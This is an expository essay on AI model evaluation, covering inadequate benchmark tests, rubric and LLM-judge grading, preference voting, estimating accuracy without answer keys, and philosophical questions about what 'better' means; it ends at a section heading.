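An audit of problems that models fail is unlikely to find tests that are too easy. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones for SWE-bench problems. The researchers ran the extra tests on the gold patch and on AI agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers examined the code to find out why.

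One issue was a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only x had missing values.

Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. Among the patches that had passed on those problems, 92 of 584 on Verified and 170 of 599 on Lite were wrong. The researchers also fixed the software that reads the test results, which had misread the names of many tests. After they fixed both the tests and this software, 169 patches on Verified and 176 on Lite no longer passed.

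The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on Verified and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Most of the changes were small. On Lite, no agent moved more than three places and no score fell by more than 2.7 points. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. The published rankings include both repairs, so they do not show how much the weak tests alone mattered.

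The extra tests also depend on the gold patch, because the method flags submitted patches that behave differently from it. A different but legitimate fix could fail these tests, so a person needs to review each discrepancy. The method also can't check problems that no agent had yet passed.

### Marking against a rubric

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics. Physicians wrote criteria for the reply to each of its 5,000 health conversations. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something harmful. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

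Suppose a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 10 | Met | Met |
| Explains why fever is dangerous at this age | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Gives a drug dose without advising the parent to check with a clinician | −8 | Met | Not met |

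Reply A gets 8 points out of 20, or 40%, and reply B gets 10, or 50%. If the physicians had set the penalty at 4 points instead of 8, A would have scored 60% and beaten B. The medical facts in the rubric and the judge's verdicts are the same under both penalties. The ranking depends on how much worse the physicians think an unsupervised dose is than a missing explanation.

To check the judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared its verdicts on a set of commonly used criteria with those of physicians who had read the same replies. OpenAI measured agreement with *macro F1*, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated separately for "met" and "not met" and then averaged. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and matched the physicians roughly as well as they matched one another. This is evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as a physician would, but not that the physicians chose the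 right criteria or gave them the right weights.

Judge models can also be too generous when they grade with a rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judge models with experts who marked people's solutions to mathematics problems. The experts insisted on the steps the rubric required, while the judge models tended to give high marks to a plausible argument or a correct final answer. In two of the examples, the judge model identified the student's main error and still gave too many points.

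Experts can also disagree about how to apply a rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the examiner who gave it 1 point thought this omission ruined it.

### Criteria that change after people see the answers

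Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people writing a rubric often don't know what they want until they have read some answers. They built a tool that suggests criteria for grading a language model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that match those marks. Nine professionals who develop language model systems tried it. As they graded, they added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. The process is circular, because people need to grade outputs to work out the criteria they grade by.

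Some of these changes correct a rubric that poorly described what a person already wanted. A manager who asks for short summaries may realize, on reading one that leaves out the price, that every summary needs the price. In other cases, the person may have had no definite preference. If the manager had never considered whether a summary should mention a competitor, seeing one that does may lead them to form a preference, and a different first example might have led to a different preference. Nine people using one tool are too narrow a sample to show how common each kind of change is. But the second kind, if it occurs, is a problem for the view that a rubric is a more or less accurate description of a fixed goal.

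Drift can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose model X often invents sources and model Y often omits warnings. An evaluator who writes the rubric while reading only X's answers will probably penalize invented sources but may not think to penalize missing warnings. A fairer approach would be to read answers from both models, settle the criteria, and then grade a new batch.

Criteria can also change after a benchmark is published. Liu, whose audit of agent leaderboards came up earlier, found that one release of τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable. When Liu regraded 800 old conversations with the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

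### What a judge model does with a reference answer

An evaluator can give a judge model a reference answer or have it grade without one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000 by the end of December.

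The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and picked the one it judged correct. The table shows how closely two of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

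| Judge | Could the judge answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference from an expert, the judges were much less reliable on questions they could not answer themselves. GPT-4o judged those questions worse when it used its own answer as the reference, because that answer was wrong. This makes it harder to test the strongest models, since the hardest questions separate those models best but are also the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

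Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that people had edited to contain a mistake and a wrong final answer. When judges graded single responses to questions that GPT-4o could answer, their agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. With a reference from an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50, close to the score with no reference. The wrong references mostly made the judges reject correct responses.

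Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. But the reference need not come from a person. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and experts checked gave an agreement of 0.61, not far below the experts' own.

Judges do not always follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade two answers, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the second answer and reject the first. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed its instructions 98.5% of the time with the original references, 77.1% with plausible replacements, and 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

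A judge that ignored the reference would have scored 0%, because it would have accepted the first answer and rejected the second. A judge that rejected both would have scored 50%. Lee and colleagues report that the judges were especially likely to wrongly reject answers that matched the replacement. GPT-4o therefore seems to have accepted an answer only if it fit both the reference and the model's own knowledge.

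Newer judges do better. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem, but their main evidence is that larger models did no better than smaller ones of the same type. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that does not.

If a reference is wrong and the judge model knows better, overruling the reference makes the mark more accurate. But the published key then no longer determines the score, so replacing the judge could change the results even if the questions, references and answers stay the same.

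Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that giving a judge a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences in other summaries as errors, though under one of two scoring methods the increase was small enough to be chance. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that people considered factually correct but that did not match an incomplete list of references. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while judges given relevant facts instead scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Answers that did match a reference were rarely wrong, so it makes sense to trust a match and to look for other evidence when an answer matches no reference.

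### Judges that favor similar models

A judge model that has no reference answer grades against its own answer, so it gives credit to models that make the same mistakes. Leaderboards that use a judge often leave it out of the ranking so that it can't favor itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that excluding the judge is not enough, because a judge also favors other models that resemble it.

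They measured resemblance by how often two models choose the same option in a multiple-choice test, compared with what their accuracy alone would produce. In a simplified form that uses only each model's chosen option, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which they agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and make their mistakes independently, both are right on 64% and both choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. The researchers' version also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.

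Nine judge models then graded, without reference answers, a range of models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. The same questions in multiple-choice form provided an independent measure of accuracy. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to agree with accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

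In one case the bias reversed the order of two models. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of questions correctly and Llama answered 51%. If we take those figures as the true accuracies, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers but may have accepted as few as 33% of Llama's, and such a difference in $w$ can put the worse model first.

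The judges in this experiment had no references, so the experiment did not measure how large the bias is when judges have them. Krumdick and colleagues found that experts' references reduced the judges' leniency towards their own answers but did not remove it.

### Checking the judge

To find out whether a judge model can be trusted, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with something else, usually human judgment. In a typical example, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labeled 540 model outputs by hand, revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts came closer to their labels, and tested the result on another 108 labeled outputs. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the labels best but would have cost too much, so they used Kimi K3. The labels serve as an answer key, so if the researchers misunderstood some of the outputs, the revised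 instructions will lead the judge to repeat their misunderstanding.

A judge model can score consistently and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Even a judge with high average agreement can rank two models in the wrong order. If it disagrees with correct human verdicts on 10% of answers, it can, in the worst case, reverse a true lead of up to 20 points, just as an answer key that is wrong on 10% of items can.

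Evaluators often use several judges so that one judge's mistakes matter less. *GPBam* (2026), a German law exam for models, takes the median score of three judges from different developers, each given a reference solution. To check the grading, it also has the judges score the reference solution, which should get a high mark. They also score the solution to a different case and an answer that merely repeats the facts, which should both get low marks.

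Taking the median of several judges' scores helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts on which a specialized grading model disagreed with the human label. Three language models gave the same verdict as that model 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Either shared blind spots or mistakes in the human labels could explain this. When every judge disagrees with the label, someone has to recheck the answer to find out whether the judges or the label is wrong.

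Some evaluators replace most human labels with a model's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which warns against trusting judges too far, acknowledges doing this. People scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its benchmark. A model scored the other 39, after being adjusted until its scores came within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. The researchers say they would otherwise have had no benchmark. For most of the benchmark, a good result therefore means agreement with a model whose scores were close to people's on a small sample.

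### Letting people vote

Evaluators can also skip references and criteria and ask people which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, made this popular. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula in which

$$P(\text{X beats Y}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_Y - s_X)/400}},$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the models' ratings. The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes. A lead of 20 points means that a model should win about 53% of its contests against the other.

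Voters' preferences replace the answer key, but they may not produce a single order. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups. The first prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the second prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and the third prefers Z to X and X to Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two thirds of the votes. If the site shows each pair equally often, all three models get the same rating. If it shows X and Y together twice as often as each of the other pairs, X comes first, about 23 points ahead of Z and 47 ahead of Y. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so how often the site pairs the models is also part of the standard they are graded against.

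A judge model's ranking is often an estimate of how people would vote. Krumdick and colleagues point out that the makers of MT-Bench and several similar tests justified their judges by how well the scores matched human preferences. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a finding that strong judges agree with people's preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges trained on human evaluations inherit people's biases and inconsistencies.

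Votes are an almost direct measure of which answers people like, provided that the voters resemble the people who will use the model. For questions of fact, votes are a proxy for correctness. A voter who knows no accounting might well prefer a clear, friendly answer that puts the cost of the telephone lease at $3,000, the amount the company paid that year, over one that gives the correct figure of $7,875.

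## Evaluating a model without a trusted answer key

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, either one could be wrong. Evaluators usually side with the reference because they assume its author knew more than the model. For the strongest models, that assumption is no longer safe in every subject, and evaluators cannot tell from the score when it fails. As shown earlier, a 95% accurate model graded against a 90% accurate key gets the same score as a 90% accurate model graded against a 95% accurate key. Hui and Walter (1980) noted in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct.

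A key that is less accurate than the models can reverse their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions and the key is right on 80 of them. Models X and Y also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, X gets 15 right and Y gets 5 right, so X's true accuracy is 95% and Y's is 85%. But only wrong answers match the key on those 20 questions, so X scores 85% and Y scores 95%.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that the order of the models always reverses on two-option questions if the models are right wherever the key is right. Real models do not fully meet this condition. When they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the order of the ten best models changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

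### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing the answers of several models is sometimes enough to estimate how accurate each one is without a key. Suppose three models answer the same large set of two-option questions. Models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of them, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. If the models make their mistakes independently and do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

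To see why, note that two models agree on a two-option question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\text{agreement} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Now let $d = 2a - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. Substituting $a = (1+d)/2$ gives

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + d_1d_2}{2}.$$

The three agreement rates therefore give $d_1d_2 = 0.48$, $d_1d_3 = 0.32$ and $d_2d_3 = 0.24$. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only $d_1$:

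$$d_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

So $d_1$ is 0.8 and model 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give $d_2 = 0.6$ and $d_3 = 0.4$, so model 2 is 80% accurate and model 3 is 70% accurate.

The square root could also be −0.8. Models with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often, so the evaluator has to rule out this case by assumption. Knowing that one of the models beats chance is enough here, because the three products are positive and so all the $d$ values have the same sign.

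The method also needs many questions. With only 100, chance could easily lower the agreement rate between models 2 and 3 from 62% to 57%. If the other two agreement rates stayed the same, the estimated accuracy of model 1 would be 102%.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Whether one model gets a question right must tell us nothing about whether another does.

### Two tests and two groups of patients

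With only two models, there is one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, so the calculation has no single solution. Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if both are given to two groups in which the disease is not equally common. Each person has one of four pairs of results, so each group gives three independent proportions, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of each group that is ill. The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups, and that the tests err independently among ill people and among healthy people.

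Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Group | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 people in a school district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| 1,322 people in a sanatorium study | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

If we treated the Mantoux test as always correct in the school district, the Tine test would appear to have detected only 14 of 18 cases, a sensitivity of 78%. Hui and Walter's method estimates the Tine test's sensitivity at 97% and the share of the school group with tuberculosis at 2.7%. The two sensitivity figures differ mostly because of the Mantoux test's false positives, as in the earlier example of an imperfect reference test.

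There is a mirror-image solution here too, in which positive results on both tests indicate health and negative results indicate disease. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test has some practical value.

They suggest that assuming independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests on the arm are a less convincing pair. But the sanatorium researchers had also given both skin tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of those patients, close to the method's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This supports the estimates of missed cases but doesn't test the estimates of false alarms.

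### Using logic as well as agreement

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) uses optimization to estimate classifiers' errors from how often the classifiers agree with each other. The method makes weaker assumptions than most earlier ones, and on two real datasets its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. A 2017 paper with the same main title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, added logical constraints between questions.

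One of their examples is a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Every cat is an animal, so there is also a mistake if a phrase is labeled a cat but not an animal. The method uses these contradictions, along with how often the classifiers agree, to find the most likely error rates. On four datasets, its estimates were again within a few percent of the true values.

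Constraints can also sometimes rule out the mirror-image solution. Suppose the classifiers all say that "Tuesday" is neither a city nor an animal. If they were all wrong, Tuesday would have to be both, which the constraints forbid. Where the constraints do not help, the 2017 method assumes that most classifiers do better than chance.

### Choosing answers to Humanity's Last Exam

FUSE is a current method in this tradition for picking the best of many answers to a question (Lee, Ma and colleagues, *FUSE*, 2026). Several *verifiers*, models that score answers for correctness, rate each answer. FUSE then estimates how good the verifiers are from the patterns in their scores, without any reference answers. It builds on earlier methods such as *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2014).

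FUSE first turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, choosing the cutoffs that make the verifiers look as close to independent as possible. It then estimates each verifier's sensitivity and specificity from how the verdicts vary together in pairs and in threes. Finally, it uses these estimates to weight the original scores and chooses the answer most likely to be right. The second step assumes that more than half of the verifiers beat chance and that, once we know whether an answer is right, the verdicts of any three verifiers are independent.

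Lee, Ma and colleagues tested FUSE on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered each question 50 times, and seven models acted as verifiers.

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 52.1% |
| Highest average score | 51.4% |
| Best single verifier, identified using the key | 53.5% |
| Statistical model trained with 5% of the key | 53.4% |
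| FUSE | 54.3% |

FUSE did best on Humanity's Last Exam, but it beat the best single verifier by only about five questions and a random choice by about 14. The researchers had removed every question that Gemini never answered correctly, so a perfect method would have scored 100%. FUSE closed less than 5% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it closed nearly two thirds of the gap for answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The verifiers' scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably contained little useful information to combine, since picking the answer with the highest average score did worse than picking at random.

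FUSE selects answers and does not rank models. Lee, Ma and colleagues suggest that later versions could rank models without an answer key or find errors in existing keys, but they have not tested either use. They also needed a key to show that FUSE worked.

### When models share mistakes

Accuracy estimates based on agreement are inaccurate when models share errors. If the three earlier models, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, made independent mistakes, models 2 and 3 would both be wrong on 6% of questions and would agree with each other on 62%. If they were both wrong on 10% instead, perhaps because they learned from the same sources, while their individual accuracies and their agreement with model 1 stayed the same, they would agree with each other on 70%.

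| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 70% | 76% |

The best model falls to second place because the method treats the extra agreement between the other two as a sign that they are right. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives the same effect for a related method, which underestimates one classifier's accuracy when the other two depend on each other. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes the agreement equations of Platanios and colleagues on similar grounds. Two classifiers' accuracies do not determine the correlation between their mistakes, so that correlation is a separate unknown.

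Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both answered a question incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

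Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Using models from different developers therefore does not guarantee independent errors. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those.

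The averages need careful interpretation, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even models that learned from different sources would therefore agree more often than random guessers. Errors in the leaderboard's key could also inflate the figures. If two models both give the right answer to a miskeyed question, the calculation counts it as a shared mistake. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models, because they make few real mistakes, and it might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

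Kim and colleagues' main measure also starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out the tendency to fail on the same questions. That tendency alone can make the agreement formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose a test has two-option questions, half of them easy and half hard. Four models answer every easy question correctly and 60% of the hard ones, with independent mistakes on the hard half. Each model is 80% accurate, but each pair agrees on 76% of the questions, so the formula gives an accuracy estimate of 86% for each model.

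A fourth model allows a partial check on independence. An evaluator can estimate model 1's accuracy using models 2 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 4. If the estimates differ by more than chance allows, at least some of the models' errors are not independent. FUSE uses a related check to choose its cutoffs. But in the example with easy and hard questions, all three estimates are 86%, so the models pass the check even though the estimate is wrong.

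### Contradictions

An evaluator can also look for mistakes by asking one model several related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules that the true answers must obey, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

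Their main test was on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.5. Since the true value stays the same, at least one of the two ratings must have been off by more than 0.25.

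Another check used the program's own recommended moves. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. The researchers found this position without knowing the right move, and could then study the board to see which estimate was wrong.

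Such failures were rare, and they became 3 to 6.6 times rarer when the program did eight times as much search. The language models of the time were much less consistent. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

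Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy than inconsistency is of error. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these tests. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then asks the opposite of each, and the model contradicts itself on 80 of the pairs. In each of those 80 pairs, exactly one answer is wrong. In the other 920, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. The model's accuracy over all 2,000 answers could therefore be anything from 4% to 96%.

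### Proofs and forecasts

For some tasks, an answer can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Someone writes the theorem in the program's formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and the program checks it. The evaluator does not need to know a proof, or even whether one exists, so this works for models that are better at mathematics than the evaluator.

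Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. One way to state it is that for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$ greater than $n$ such that $p + 2$ is also prime. If the person writing it forgets "greater than $n$", the statement becomes trivial, and a model can give a valid one-line proof by choosing $p = 3$. Other mistakes are harder to notice. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 minus 5 is 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean the same thing.

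Checking one statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof, so the risk of a wrong reference is smaller, but not zero. The evaluator also decides which theorems to include and whether to give any credit for a correct proof in ordinary prose. A model that finds the right argument but writes poor Lean will fail if only formal proofs count.

With forecasts, the evaluator can wait for the outcome and use it to score the forecast. A common scoring rule for probabilities is the *Brier score*, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Because this is squared error applied to probabilities, chance in the outcomes adds the same amount on average to every forecast's score, as shown earlier. The evaluator can therefore reward accurate probabilities without knowing the true ones.

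A single event is weak evidence, however. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is better than one of 90%. But the event will probably happen, and then the 90% forecast gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. Over 100 independent events of this kind, the 70% forecaster gets the better average score about 98% of the time.

Scoring predictions against real events also has limits. A question such as "Will the government fall by June?" needs a rule for what counts as falling and a source for deciding whether it happened. The evaluator has to choose which events to ask about and make sure the model could not have learned the results in training. Outcomes can take years to arrive, and some can never be observed. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime if the suspect is in jail. If courts jail the people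 they consider most dangerous, a model's predictions that some of those people are safe can't be scored.

### How many true labels a judge model can save

When trustworthy references are expensive, an evaluator can buy them for a small sample, have a judge model grade the whole test, and use the sample to correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of a model's answers on a large test. Experts check a random sample of 500 answers and accept 80%, while the judge accepts 85% of the same sample. The judge seems to overestimate the score by 5 points, so the corrected score is 79%.

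Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this saves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. They prove that, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make a random sample of true labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size. If the judge marks answers correctly no more often than the model gives correct answers, and does so at least half the time, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of true labels needed.

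Even an accurate judge may save only this much, because high accuracy doesn't guarantee useful verdicts. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts are useless. The table shows how much three judges with 90% accuracy on this model's answers could save.

| Judge's mistakes | True labels needed for the precision of 1,000 |
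|---|---|
| It rejects some right answers and accepts no wrong ones | 556 |
| It makes equal numbers of both mistakes | 802 |
| It accepts every answer | 1,000 |

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, the chatbot test, the possible saving was often well below half. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little, but did not raise the saving above half when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

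A judge's bias differs from model to model, so the evaluator can't correct it once and reuse the correction instead of collecting new labels. Kim and colleagues found that judges without reference answers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each pair of judge and model against true labels.

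*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. How much this helps depends on how well the evaluator knows those rates. In the earlier example, a grading method that rejected 10% of good answers and accepted 20% of bad ones scored a model at 62% when its true success rate was 60%. If the evaluator knew only that the method accepted between 10% and 30% of bad answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 65%.

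The limit of one half does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, since a judge may then be more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues note that if a majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model, their labels can also reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. For the hardest questions, an evaluator would still need a substantial number of references from a source more reliable than the model.

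## Whether a standard can itself be right or wrong

Scores and many rankings depend on the standard, but this does not establish the stronger claim that there is no fact about which model is better apart from a standard. Philosophers have asked similar questions about the word "good" and about how anyone could check a test of truth. Their arguments show that "better" is incomplete until someone specifies what the model is better at, but they do not show that the rest is entirely a matter of choice.

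### Better at what?

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "Red" is *predicative*, because "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a sharp-eyed but color-blind friend can see that it is a car, the two of you can conclude that it is a red car. "Good" is *attributive*, because according to Geach a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing. You could not learn that something is a good car by combining one person's report that it is good with another's that it is a car.

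Whether something counts as big depends on what it is compared with. A big flea is still a small animal. Likewise, the model that writes the best database queries isn't necessarily the best model overall.

Some nouns supply the missing standard. A hygrometer measures humidity, and Geach argues that anyone who does not know this does not really know what the word means. Other nouns, such as "event", are too empty to supply one. He thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, although it was bad for Caesar as a living organism and a good fate for him as a man who wanted to be worshipped.

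The term "language model" falls somewhere in between. Technically, a language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, so a better one would predict text more accurately. But people who compare chatbots usually care about something else, such as help with software or medical advice, and the term doesn't specify which.

Although "better" is incomplete in this way, it is not a matter of taste. Once the task is fixed, the answer is no longer up to the evaluator, as in the earlier wheat example. Geach compares "good" to "the square of". There is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, someone who disapproves of burglary can still recognize a good burglar.

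Other philosophers object that "good" and "bad" can also be complete on their own. A person can call a landmine a bad thing while admitting that it works perfectly. People might say the same of a very capable model that they wish nobody had built. But that judgment is about whether the model should exist, which benchmark rankings are not meant to answer.

A more serious difficulty is that a purpose may be too general to settle a comparison. Suppose one hygrometer is accurate to within 1% but takes ten minutes, while another is accurate to within 3% and takes ten seconds. The purpose of measuring humidity is not specific enough to determine which is better. The first is better for a museum display case, where the air changes slowly, and the second for a greenhouse with vents that open every few minutes. Some purposes may never become specific enough. For example, two physicians could agree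 completely about what medical advice is for and still disagree about how much a missing warning matters.

A dataset's history may not supply the purpose either. Högberg and colleagues note that Adult, a dataset often used to test classifiers, was originally collected to demonstrate a data visualization program. That history doesn't show what a high score on it is good for.

### Checking the standard

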